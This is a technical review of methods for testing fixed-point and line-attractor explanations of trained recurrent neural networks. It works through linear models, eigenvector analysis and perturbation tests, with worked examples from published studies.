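# Testing fixed-point explanations of recurrent networks by perturbation and reduced models

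## What a fixed-point explanation claims

The units of a recurrent neural network feed back on one another, so the network's activity at each moment depends on its activity a moment earlier as well as on its current input. Engineers have used such networks for speech, text and video, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the network produces the right outputs, but it does not show how the network produces them, and examining a single unit's activity seldom helps.

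One way to explain a trained recurrent network is to treat it as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point (the network's state) through a space, and to look for the places where the point stops. Sussillo and Barak proposed in *Opening the Black Box* (2013) that these fixed points, together with the simple motion around them, can show how the network does its task. Such a fixed-point explanation often looks very convincing when drawn as a few marked points with arrows between them. Testing it requires first specifying what it claims.

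### Where the state stops

The state of a network, written h, is the vector of all its unit activities at one time step. With x for the input, a single function F produces each new state:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

A network of a hundred units traces a path through a hundred-dimensional space. Its visited states are the states it reaches on its ordinary task inputs.

A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged under a stated constant input x*, so that F(h*, x*) = h*. A different constant input generally gives different fixed points. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes an extreme case in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier. Its fixed point moves at every step and the state follows one step behind, so the state is always near a fixed point but never settles.

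A fixed point is an attractor if the state returns to it after any small displacement, and a repeller if small displacements grow in every direction. A saddle attracts along most directions and repels along a few. At a slow point, the update changes the state so little that it is nearly fixed on the time scale of the task. This can be enough for a network that only has to hold a memory for fifty steps.

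Running a network forward finds attractors and running it backward finds repellers, but neither finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak's way around this is to minimise a quantity q, half the squared speed of the state. For a network that moves in steps,

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x*) − h|²

which is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. An optimiser starts from a visited state, holds the input constant and slides h downhill until q stops falling or drops below a cut-off. It does this many times over from different visited states, because q has many valleys and the interesting ones lie near where the network actually operates. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, still gives essentially this recipe.

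Researchers choose the cut-off, and it varies between papers. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a fixed point when q is below 10⁻¹⁰. *JEDI* (2026) uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) ranks about a thousand candidates per memory period and keeps the hundred slowest for its stability analysis. These numbers are hard to compare because some definitions of q include the factor of one half and others leave it out. Converting q back into drift helps. With the formula above, q = 10⁻⁴ means a speed of about 0.014 per step, which is harmless over ten steps but adds up to 1.4 over a hundred if the state keeps moving in the same direction.

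### The linear model

Close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, write it in this form:

h(t+1) − h* ≈ J (h(t) − h*) + K (x(t) − x*)

J is the recurrent Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of F with respect to the state. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's next activity per small change in unit j's present activity. K is the input Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of F with respect to the input. At a slow point, the linear approximation has one more term, the small constant drift F(h*, x*) − h*.

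For a linear approximation to be valid, Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both the drift and the quadratic term that the approximation drops. Around a slow point, this condition holds only in a ring-shaped region, because the drift dominates closer in and the quadratic term dominates farther out. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, take the stricter view that linear approximations are valid around fixed points but not slow points, and that even around a fixed point they cannot cover a region with several separate fixed points. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an approximation around a slow point can be decent for a limited time but does not mathematically guarantee where the state ends up.

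The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that motion near a hyperbolic fixed point has the same qualitative form as the linear model at that point. A fixed point is hyperbolic if every pattern of activity near it either grows or decays. The theorem therefore doesn't cover fixed points where a pattern persists without growing or decaying, which explanations of memory usually need. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this gap and report that it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

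The linear model splits into modes, which are independent patterns of activity. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ and a right eigenvector r, the direction in which its activity lies, with J r = λ r. After k steps the mode has been multiplied by λᵏ, so it fades if |λ| is below 1, grows if |λ| is above 1, and keeps its size if |λ| is exactly 1. If λ is complex, the activity also rotates. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) converts λ into a time constant, 1/|ln |λ||. A mode with λ = 0.99 takes about a hundred steps to fall to 37 percent of its starting size, and one with λ = 0.5 takes about a step and a half.

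Each mode also has a left eigenvector ℓ, with ℓJ = λℓ. If ℓ and r are scaled so that ℓ·r = 1, the dot product ℓ·d is the amount of the mode that a displacement d excites. After k steps, d therefore becomes the sum over all modes of λᵏ (ℓ·d) r. In a trained network, ℓ and r usually point in different directions, and a two-unit example shows why.

### A two-unit integrator

Take two units and no input, with the update h(t+1) = J h(t) and

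J = [[1, 1], [0, 0.5]]

The output is unit 1's value. At each step, unit 1 adds unit 2's value to its own. Unit 2 halves its value at each step and receives nothing from unit 1. A state (c, 0) does not change, whatever the value of c, so the fixed points form a line, and the state settles onto that line from either side. This is a line attractor, a line of fixed or slow points along which position stores a continuous value.

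To find the right eigenvectors, write r = (a, b). Then J r = (a + b, 0.5b), which must equal (λa, λb). The second coordinate requires 0.5b = λb, so either b = 0 or λ = 0.5. If b = 0, the first coordinate gives λ = 1 and r = (1, 0). If λ = 0.5, it gives a + b = 0.5a, so b = −a/2 and r = (2, −1).

A left eigenvector ℓ = (c, d) satisfies ℓJ = λℓ, where ℓJ = (c, c + 0.5d). For λ = 1, the second component gives c + 0.5d = d, so d = 2c and ℓ = (1, 2). For λ = 0.5, the first component gives c = 0.5c, so c = 0. Scaling ℓ so that its dot product with the right eigenvector (2, −1) is 1 gives ℓ = (0, −1).

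| Mode | Eigenvalue | Right eigenvector | Left eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Fast | 0.5 | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |

A displacement of (0, 1) from the origin initially leaves the output at 0. The state then moves to (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.25) and (1.75, 0.125), and approaches (2, 0), where the output is 2. The left eigenvector gives this final output directly, since (1, 2)·(0, 1) = 2. A displacement of (2, −1) moves the output to 2 immediately, but the output then falls to 1, then 0.5, and approaches 0, because (1, 2)·(2, −1) = 0.

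So the persistent activity lies entirely in unit 1, yet displacing unit 2 affects it twice as much as displacing unit 1 by the same amount. This is because the connection is one-way, so activity in unit 2 passes into unit 1 over the next few steps and none comes back. If J were symmetric, with every connection matched by an equal one in return, transposing J r = λ r would give rJ = λr, and the same vector would be both a left and a right eigenvector. Training does not ordinarily force J to be symmetric.

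The geometry comes to the same thing. A left eigenvector has to be perpendicular to the right eigenvectors of all the other modes, here to (2, −1), and it can line up with its own right eigenvector only if the modes are perpendicular to each other. (Strictly, the condition for this is that J be normal, a class somewhat wider than the symmetric matrices.)

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, derive the general rule for how far an input pulse moves the state along a line attractor. Once the decaying modes have died out, the displacement equals the dot product of the pulse with the left eigenvector. They call this eigenvector the selection vector because it determines which inputs have a lasting effect.

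### Three typical explanations

The usual explanation of how a network remembers a bit is that each value has its own attractor, with a saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak's smallest illustration has two variables that change at the rates (1 − h₁²)h₂ and h₁/2 − h₂. It has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at the origin. Time is continuous here, so a mode grows when its eigenvalue is above 0, rather than above 1 as in discrete time. The matrix of derivatives at the origin is [[0, 1], [0.5, −1]], with eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37. States near the saddle therefore move in along the stable direction and leave along the unstable one, towards whichever attractor is on their side. Sussillo and Barak explained a trained three-bit memory, the flip-flop network, with eight attractors and saddles between them. That explanation implies that an input pulse flips a stored bit if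 it is strong enough to carry the state past the boundary at the saddle, and otherwise leaves the bit unchanged.

The line attractor explains how a network accumulates evidence. The state's position on the line is the running total. Each piece of evidence moves the state along the line by its dot product with the selection vector, and this dot product is near zero for uninformative inputs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this explanation for networks that judge whether a review is favourable. If one linear model with λ = 1 holds all along the line, the contributions add, so their order cannot matter.

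More recently, Marraffa and colleagues re-analysed a hundred-unit decision network that an earlier group had explained by a line attractor. They too found a slow one-dimensional structure, but with the sensory input on, it contains two attractors and an unstable point between them. The input shifts that unstable point and so changes which starting states lead to which choice. In one case, the input's push along the slow curve is towards the wrong choice, but the network still reaches the right one. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of input. Marraffa and colleagues hold it constant, which makes it a parameter of the system, whereas a brief pulse displaces the state. Still, pushing the state along a line and moving the boundary between choices are different mechanisms, and a plot of slow points alone would not be enough to distinguish them.

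A third kind of explanation covers oscillations. The fixed point sits in the middle of the loop and has a pair of complex eigenvalues, so nearby states spiral outward at a frequency set by the eigenvalues. Sussillo and Barak explained a sine-wave generator this way in 2013, although the states it visited lay far from the fixed points. An unstable spiral in a linear model grows without limit, so something nonlinear has to stop the growth. In a sine-wave network they chose themselves, Marraffa and colleagues found that the growth is stopped by an attracting closed loop on a curved two-dimensional surface that grows out of the fixed point.

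### Existence, description and dependence

Each of these explanations combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that the points exist, and the second is that the linear model describes the motion. The third, which is the only causal claim, is that the network's output depends on this structure, so that changing the structure and nothing else would change the output in the way the explanation implies.

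The claim that fixed points exist is the easiest to establish and the least informative. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated where the fixed points lie in a standard model of a chaotic network and found that they and the network's activity occupy separate shells of the state space. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks*, contrast this with low-dimensional systems, where fixed points do structure the motion. Networks that do the same task can also have different fixed points. Smith and colleagues took a network that had already learned a three-bit memory and trained it further with an added penalty, and its fixed points rearranged. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, however, treats it as settled that networks trained on one task share the layout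 of their fixed points.

How well a fixed-point explanation describes a network is a matter of degree and can be measured. In the Continuous Thought Machine, the linear model implies that the distance from the state to the fixed point should shrink to a median of 0.14 of its size in one step, and the measured median is 0.11. This is good agreement, but more than one mechanism can fit the same data well. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Models whose internal dynamics changed with the context fitted about as well as models whose inputs changed. Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks with widely different mixtures of these mechanisms, and the averaged activity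 looked much the same in all of them.

Dependence can fail even when existence and description hold perfectly. Suppose a network contains two copies of the two-unit integrator, both receiving the same inputs, and the output is taken only from the second copy. The first copy has its line of fixed points, its linear model is exact, and its position on the line matches the settled output on every trial. Yet erasing the first copy would not change the output. This is easy to see from the wiring of four units, but when hundreds of units all feed into one another, testing dependence requires intervening on the network.

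## Writing down predictions and rival explanations before testing

An intervention tests an explanation only if the researcher has worked out beforehand which result would count against it. A picture of fixed points with arrows between them doesn't specify that result, because a researcher can usually interpret the picture to fit whatever the network did. The first step is therefore to turn the picture into statements that could prove false, and to pair each with a rival explanation under which it would be false.

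### Four predictions from a line attractor

Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote down such statements for networks that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They began with an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and overwrites, trained on Yelp reviews. As it processed a review, its state drifted from the centre of a narrow region towards one end if the review was favourable and towards the other if it was unfavourable. This looked like a line attractor, and they drew four predictions from that hypothesis. The last column of the table adds a rival explanation that each prediction would exclude if confirmed.

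| Prediction | Measurement | Rival it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed points lie along a curve that lines up with the readout weights, which turn the state into an output | Positions of about 500 fixed points | A separate attractor for each verdict, or a memory that the output ignores |
| Without input, the state soon reaches the nearest fixed point and then hardly moves | Speed of the state without input, and time constants of the modes | A leaky memory that loses the start of a review |
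| Near every fixed point, favourable and unfavourable words displace the state in separable ways | Immediate displacement for each word | A network in which a word's effect depends on what came before it |
| The recurrent dynamics turn these displacements into movement along the curve | Left and right eigenvectors of the slowest mode | A running total that some other part of the activity carries |

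The first prediction is about geometry, while the second is about motion and was tested with two measurements. Without input, the state slowed almost to a stop within a few steps, but a memory that loses one percent per word would also look nearly still. The time constants are stronger evidence. The slowest mode had a time constant of about a thousand words and the next two about a hundred, while the average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, a time constant of a thousand preserves 84 percent of the first word's contribution, and a time constant of a hundred preserves only 17 percent.

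The third prediction concerns the immediate effect of an input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues labelled words as favourable, unfavourable or neutral using a separate classifier that only counts words, so the labels did not come from the network under test.

Only the fourth prediction is about cause, since it attributes the running total to the recurrent connections. But the test of it was also geometric. The dot product of a word's displacement with the left eigenvector was near zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for favourable and unfavourable ones, and the right eigenvector lined up with the curve far better than random vectors did. These results were all calculated from the linear model, without changing the network to see whether its output changed.

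The four-unit network with an idle copy of the integrator shows what such calculations can miss. The integrator and its copy always hold the same value, so a search from visited states finds fixed points of the form (c, 0, c, 0). These lie on a line whose direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the readout weights. Two random directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.05, so 0.71 would look like an excellent match, even though half of the activity along the line belongs to the idle copy. The eigenvalues would at least reveal a discrepancy, because two modes would have λ = 1 and the explanation includes only one.

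The predictions could fail, and one network did depart from them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried four types of network on three collections of reviews. In a network without gates trained on Yelp reviews, they found an unstable oscillation and a different solution. That network still classified 92.96 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 95.05 percent for the LSTM and 93.37 percent for the word-counting classifier.

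### Turning the eigenvector or changing the input

Rival explanations matter even more when they include the same line attractor. In a task that Pagan and colleagues gave to rats, the rat hears a 1.3-second train of pulses, each of which comes from the left or right and has a high or low pitch. A cue tells the rat whether to judge by location or pitch. A network that does this task must add up the location evidence in the location context and ignore it in the pitch context.

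Suppose a line attractor stores the total and has the same direction in both contexts. Let b be the effective input, the displacement that one location pulse causes in a single step (the input Jacobian times the pulse). Each pulse then changes the stored total by ℓ·b, where ℓ is the left eigenvector of the persistent mode. If location counts in context 1 but not in context 2, ℓ₁·b₁ must be large and ℓ₂·b₂ must be near zero.

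According to Pagan and colleagues, Mante and colleagues trained networks on a similar task in 2013 and concluded that the left eigenvector changes direction with context, so the same input has an effect in one context but not in the other. This became the leading explanation of how the brain does this. The rival explanation is that the input itself changes, for example because an earlier stage of processing weakens it when it is irrelevant.

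A short calculation separates the two contributions. Write Δℓ for ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ and Δb for b₁ − b₂. Then ℓ₁ = mean(ℓ) + ½Δℓ and ℓ₂ = mean(ℓ) − ½Δℓ, and the same goes for b. Multiplying out gives

ℓ₁·b₁ = mean(ℓ)·mean(b) + ½ Δℓ·mean(b) + ½ mean(ℓ)·Δb + ¼ Δℓ·Δb

ℓ₂·b₂ = mean(ℓ)·mean(b) − ½ Δℓ·mean(b) − ½ mean(ℓ)·Δb + ¼ Δℓ·Δb

When the second line is subtracted from the first, the outer terms cancel:

ℓ₁·b₁ − ℓ₂·b₂ = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)·mean(b) + mean(ℓ)·(b₁ − b₂)

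The first term on the right is the contribution of the turning eigenvector, and the second is the contribution of the changing input. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every network and is not evidence for either explanation. But it replaces the vague question of which explanation is correct with two numbers that add up to the whole effect.

Pagan and colleagues split the input term again, according to whether the change of input lies along the line attractor (direct) or at right angles to it (indirect). Any network that solves the task with parallel line attractors is then a mixture of three components, and they plot each mixture as a point in a triangle.

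The two-unit integrator can illustrate each corner of the triangle. Its line attractor lies along unit 1, which is also the output. In the first network below, context removes the connection from unit 2 to unit 1, which changes the left eigenvector from (1, 2) to (1, 0). In the other two, the connections stay the same and the input changes. The last column gives the difference in unit 1's value between the contexts, from the pulse onwards.

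| What context changes | b₁ and b₂ | ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ | Difference over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eigenvector | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | (1, 2) and (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … 2 |
| Input, at right angles to the line | (0, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 2) and (1, 2) | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … 2 |
| Input, along the line | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 2) and (1, 2) | 2, 2, 2, 2, … 2 |

In all three networks, a pulse has a final effect of 2 when it is relevant and 0 when it is not. A direct change of input has its full effect at once, whereas the other two mechanisms rely on the recurrent dynamics to produce the difference between relevant and irrelevant pulses, and do so at exactly the same rate.

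Pagan and colleagues propose measuring this time course instead of trial averages. They estimate how a single pulse moves the activity along the choice axis in each context, then take the difference between contexts. They fit a straight line to that difference and use its slope to measure how direct the mechanism is. In recordings from seven rats, the slope varied a lot between animals, and even between location and pitch within one animal.

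Pagan and colleagues also derived a prediction about behaviour. If the difference between contexts takes time to develop, a pulse just before the decision has too little time to produce it, so context should alter the weight of late pulses less than that of early ones. If the difference is immediate, context should alter the weight of early and late pulses equally. The neural and behavioural slopes should therefore be related, and they were, with a correlation of −0.73 across two stimulus features in seven rats. To rule out a correlation caused by using the same data twice, they took the neural slope from the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural slope from the second half. The sample is small, and the correlation for each feature alone reached only P < 0.1, but the prediction was specific and could easily have failed.

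The measurement cannot distinguish a turning eigenvector from an indirect change of input. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because their recordings do not give them the left eigenvector. In an artificial network, researchers can separate the two by displacing the state by mean(b) in both contexts, with no stimulus. The lasting effects are ℓ₁·mean(b) and ℓ₂·mean(b), and their difference equals the eigenvector term of the identity. This difference is 2 in the table's first network, which is the whole effect, and 0 in the other two.

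### A prediction that could not fail

However, the result depends on what counts as the state. In the networks of Pagan and colleagues, each unit sums its inputs and passes the sum through a saturating curve. The state can be either the sums (the activations) or the curve's outputs (the firing rates). Both describe the same network, but the share of the effect attributed to each mechanism differs between them.

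Let D be the diagonal matrix of the curve's slopes at the fixed point, W the recurrent weights and i the raw input. If the network is described by its firing rates, the effective input is D i and the recurrent matrix is D W. Context moves the fixed point, which changes D, so the effective input can change along with the eigenvector. If the network is described by its activations, the effective input is i, which is the same in both contexts, and the recurrent matrix is W D. If ℓ is a left eigenvector of D W, then ℓD is a left eigenvector of W D. The pulse's total effect is ℓD i in both descriptions, with D counted as part of the input when using firing rates and as part of the eigenvector when using activations.

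Mante and colleagues used activations. With that choice, Δb is zero by construction, so for any network the analysis attributes the entire effect to the eigenvector. The push test has the same problem, because displacing the activations by i amounts to delivering the stimulus.

When Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis with firing rates on a thousand newly trained networks of a hundred units, most of them still lay near the eigenvector corner. So the 2013 conclusion about trained networks largely survived, but now on the strength of an analysis that could have contradicted it. (Mante is one of the authors of the newer paper.)

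The idea that the task requires this mechanism did not hold up. Pagan and colleagues took trained networks, recalculated only the stimulus input weights, and obtained working networks anywhere in the triangle. They locate the fixed points with the stimulus switched off, so changing these weights does not change the fixed points, recurrent Jacobians or eigenvectors. Two networks can therefore match in all of these, including a left eigenvector that turns with context, and still select the relevant stimulus by different mechanisms. To show that a network uses this mechanism, it is not enough to observe that the eigenvector turns, because the change in the eigenvector must also have a large dot product with the mean input.

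Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, trained networks in which the left eigenvector cannot turn between contexts. The recurrent weight matrix W has rank one, which means that it is a column vector m times a row vector n. Every row of D W is then a multiple of n, so the left eigenvector points along n in every context. The networks still learned the task, by changing the input. The irrelevant stimulus remained clearly visible in their activity, but in directions that have no effect on the total. Seeing it there is therefore not evidence against a change of input.

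### Training networks away from the usual solution

All the networks described so far for the context task have line attractors. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked whether a network could solve the task without them. They first trained a reference network of 128 units. They then trained a second network on the same task, adding a penalty that was larger the more accurately a linear function of its activity predicted the reference network's activity. They trained a third network with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

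The penalty ignored the part of the activity that reaches the output, because any two networks that give the right answers must share it. It measured how well the new network predicts the reference. If it had measured how well the reference predicts the new network, the new network could have lowered it by copying the reference solution and adding large amounts of irrelevant activity. Adding irrelevant activity doesn't lower the penalty that was used, because the hidden copy would still predict the reference perfectly.

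For comparison, Qian and Pehlevan trained forty ordinary networks per task, with ten random seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. They used three tasks:

- In context-dependent integration, all the ordinary networks had the usual two lines of fixed points, one per context. The penalised networks had unstable fixed points with oscillating modes, and their activity did not run along them. Qian and Pehlevan compared the eigenvalues at representative fixed points and found modes on the border between growth and decay only in the reference network.
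- In the three-bit memory, the reference network had the familiar cube of eight attractors. The first penalised network had no fixed point that stabilised any of the eight outputs. The second had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none of them attracted.
- In a task that requires remembering an angle, the ordinary networks held it on a ring of fixed points. The first penalised network held it in a rotating pattern, so the direction that encoded the angle kept changing during the delay.

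The penalised networks usually performed somewhat worse under their training conditions, and their outputs on the three-bit memory task had small but visible errors. In harder conditions, they sometimes did better than the ordinary networks. One integrated better when the stimulus was very noisy, and another remembered angles better when both the noise and the share of the trial spent remembering were high. The other penalised network on the angle task seems simply to have learned it less well. With only two penalised networks per task, these results show that other solutions exist but not how common they are. Qian and Pehlevan also inferred how these networks work from their trajectories, decoding and linear models, without perturbing the state or removing anything, so their explanations need causal tests as much as the earlier ones did.

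Still, the results show that a network's ability to remember a value does not prove that it has a line attractor. Ordinary training strongly favours some solutions, as the forty ordinary networks and the thousand networks of Pagan and colleagues show, so a line attractor is a sensible first guess for a network trained that way, but it still has to be tested in that network. Qian and Pehlevan point out that one could also build a network from two populations of units, one for each solution. Such a network would contain a real line attractor that accounts for only part of its output.

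### What to fix in advance

The first thing to decide is which networks to test. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, covering 96 configurations with 30 random seeds each. They found much the same arrangement of fixed points across types of network. Their comparison required equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded the fewer than 10 percent of networks whose number differed from the most common one. This was reasonable for their purpose, but those networks are the most interesting ones in a test of whether all networks share a mechanism. The rule for excluding any network should therefore be set before anyone looks at its fixed points. It also helps to form the hypothesis using networks trained from some seeds and test it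 on networks trained from others.

The same plan should specify the choices that define the explanation: whether the state means activations or firing rates, the cut-off for slow points, the fixed points around which to linearize, and the number of persistent modes. In the context task, the same survey found that networks without gates integrated with a single mode whose eigenvalue was 1, while gated networks used many modes with eigenvalues near 1. A test that requires exactly one such mode would fail the gated networks, although they also integrate along a line attractor.

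Held-out inputs should be ones for which the rival explanations predict different results. More ordinary trials add little if every explanation predicts success on them. Single pulses at different times can distinguish a direct change of input from a slow one, and longer trials can reveal a leak that is not visible in short ones.

The displacement caused by one ordinary input pulse is a good unit for the size of a push, provided it keeps the state where the linear model holds. Pushes of several sizes, chosen beforehand, test whether the lasting effect grows in proportion to the push, as the linear model implies.

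A matched control has the same size as the real intervention but a predicted effect of zero, so it has to be at right angles to the left eigenvector. In the original two-unit integrator, a push of (1, 2) eventually moves the output by 5, while a push of (2, −1) has the same length and no lasting effect. A researcher who looked only at the line attractor might mistakenly choose a control at right angles to the line, along unit 2. A push of the same length in that direction moves the output by about 4.5, almost as much as the real intervention.

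Finally, the plan should state what result would count as failure, preferably as a number. For the context task, a suitable number is the eigenvector term's share of the total difference between contexts, measured by pushing the state by mean(b) in each context. The share is 1 if the turning of the eigenvector accounts for the whole difference, and 0 if the input does. A researcher might decide that a share below one half in more than a fifth of the test networks refutes the claim that the eigenvector is the main mechanism in networks trained this way. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they are much harder to set fairly once the results are known. The plan also has to allow for a third outcome, in which the stimulus has a lasting effect but the pushes have none in either context. That result would cast doubt on the line attractor, and therefore on both explanations, since they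 depend on it.

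## Predicting responses to new inputs from the linear model

The easiest test requires no changes to the network. The researcher picks an input not used in the analysis, predicts the response with the linear model, and compares the prediction with the network's actual response. If the two differ greatly, the linear model does not describe the network's motion, and there is little point in using it to choose pushes or ablations.

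### Calculating the prediction

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the expansion point, which is the fixed or slow point h* and the constant input x* around which to linearize. The usual choice is the point nearest to the current state. For pulses or words, x* is normally zero, and for a context cue that stays on, it is the value of the cue.
2. Compute the recurrent Jacobian J and the input Jacobian K at that point, by automatic differentiation.
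3. Predict the next state as F(h*, x*) + J(h(t) − h*) + K(x(t) − x*). Writing F(h*, x*) instead of h* keeps the small drift of a slow point.
4. Run the full network from the same state on the same input, and measure the difference.

The choice of expansion point is the weakest part of this method. As Smith and colleagues point out, the standard search finds many fixed points but gives no rule for deciding which one applies to a given state. Repeating the prediction with the second-nearest fixed point shows how much the result depends on this choice. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested their choice of x* by replacing zero with the average word vector. Their results did not change, but the average was within 0.008 of zero, so a noticeable change was unlikely.

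For a sequence of inputs near one fixed point, the predicted contributions to the final state add. An input x that arrives k steps before the end contributes JᵏKx, or equivalently the sum of λᵏ(ℓ·Kx) r over the modes. In the linear model, no input changes the effect of any other, which makes the model easy to interpret but is also a strong claim that a well-chosen input can refute.

### One step ahead or a whole run

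Researchers can compare the linear model with the network in two ways, and the results can differ greatly. In one-step prediction, the researcher resets the linear model to the network's true state at every step and uses it to predict only the next state. In free running, the linear model is given the starting state and the inputs, and then computes each new state from its own previous prediction.

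The relation between the two is easy to derive when the expansion point stays the same. Let ε(t) be the one-step error, the network's next state minus the linear prediction from the true state. Let e(t) be the gap between the network and the free-running model. Then

e(t+1) = J e(t) + ε(t)

Errors in modes that decay quickly soon fade, but errors in a persistent mode with λ = 1 do not, so after n steps the gap along a line attractor is the sum of all n values of ℓ·ε. Free running is therefore hardest in networks that store information. The overall size of ε is a poor guide to this gap, because a large error orthogonal to ℓ soon disappears, while a small error along ℓ accumulates if it keeps the same sign.

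Suppose a network adds up evidence with λ = 1, but the linear model has λ = 0.99. Each one-step prediction is off by less than one percent of the state. After 175 inputs of size 1, about the length of an average Yelp review, the network's state is 175 and the free-running model's state is 83.

Between these extremes, the researcher can restore the true state every five, twenty or a hundred steps and plot the error against the interval. The plot shows how long the linear model stays accurate, and the researcher can compare that time with how long the task requires the network to remember something.

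### Baselines for a small error

The usual measure is the relative error, |h − h_lin| / |h|, where h is the network's state and h_lin is the state the linear model predicts. For an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues report a one-step relative error of around 10 percent.

This 10 percent error is hard to judge because the measure divides by the length of the state, not by the distance it moves. If a state has a length of 10 and each word moves it by 1, predicting no change also gives an error of about 10 percent. A more informative measure is |h(t+1) − h_lin| / |h(t+1) − h(t)|, which equals 1 when the linear model does no better than predicting no change. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't report the error from predicting no change, and they found that the LSTM's state often moved slowly even at the start of a run without input.

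A stronger baseline is a linear model fitted by regression. The researcher records ordinary runs and finds the matrices A and B and the constant c that minimise the squared error of h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t) + c. No other single linear model has a smaller mean squared one-step error on those recordings, so a Jacobian from one fixed point cannot beat it there. The interesting result is how close the Jacobian comes without any fitting. A set of Jacobians from many fixed points can beat the fitted model, and if it does so on new inputs, the differences between the fixed points help predict the network's responses.

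When the linearized LSTM ran freely, small errors accumulated until its trajectory diverged from the original network's, and it classified reviews much worse. Yet a linear model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly on the reviews was only around 3 percent worse than the LSTM. Linear dynamics can therefore achieve most of the LSTM's performance, and they attribute the failure to errors in the approximation. The directly trained model doesn't support the fixed-point explanation of the LSTM, though, because its states need not correspond to the LSTM's. One remedy for the accumulating error is a linear model that switches between expansion points. Smith and colleagues trained such a model jointly with the network and could run it through whole held-out trials.

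### Predicting the frequency of a sine wave

In 2013, Sussillo and Barak compared a number calculated from the linear model with the task itself. They trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, with a constant input to specify the frequency. For each input, they found the fixed point in the middle of the loop and calculated its eigenvalues. (The four slowest waves had a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside.)

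Each of the 51 fixed points had exactly two unstable modes, whose eigenvalues formed a complex pair a ± iω. In continuous time, such a pair rotates at ω radians per unit of time, so ω is the predicted output frequency. This prediction agreed very well with the target frequency in all 51 cases.

Calculating ω requires only the connection strengths and the position of a point that the network does not visit while it oscillates, so its agreement with the measured frequencies is hard to dismiss as an accident. A straight line would have predicted the frequencies too, since the inputs and the targets both rose in equal steps, but it would have to be fitted to known frequencies. The network had trained on all 51 inputs, so this was not a test on new ones. A stricter test would set the input halfway between two trained values and calculate ω before measuring the frequency of the output.

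Since the loops lie far from the fixed points, Sussillo and Barak also checked the linear approximation directly. For all 51 trajectories, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term. This satisfies their condition for a valid linear model, but the quadratic term could still be up to half as large as the linear one. A correction of that size could leave the frequency nearly unchanged and still determine the size of the loop, which the linear model cannot predict.

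### Replacing a network with a succession of linear models

Sussillo and Barak tested free running on a different network, which had 100 units and had to output the average height of the last two pulses it received. Each pulse lasted one second and had a random height between −1 and 1. The network stored the two heights as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. When a new pulse arrived, the network had to discard the older value, move the more recent one into its place, and store the new one.

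They collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. This cut-off was a compromise, because a stricter one makes each linear model more accurate but a looser one covers more of the sheet. They ran the full network through the one-second pulse, then ran the network and its linear replacement separately for 20 seconds, both starting from the state the network had reached. At every time step, the replacement used the linear model of the slow point nearest to its own current state. They used a linear readout to compare the two stored values in the network with those in the replacement.

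| Transition | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| New pulse becomes the most recent value | 0.0067 | 0.08 |
| Most recent value becomes the older value | 0.074 | 0.27 |

Guessing zero for every new pulse would give a mean squared error of 0.33, so 0.0067 is a good result. The linear model's predictions were much less accurate for the other transition, and even 0.0067 is far above the full network's error on the task, which was about 10⁻⁷.

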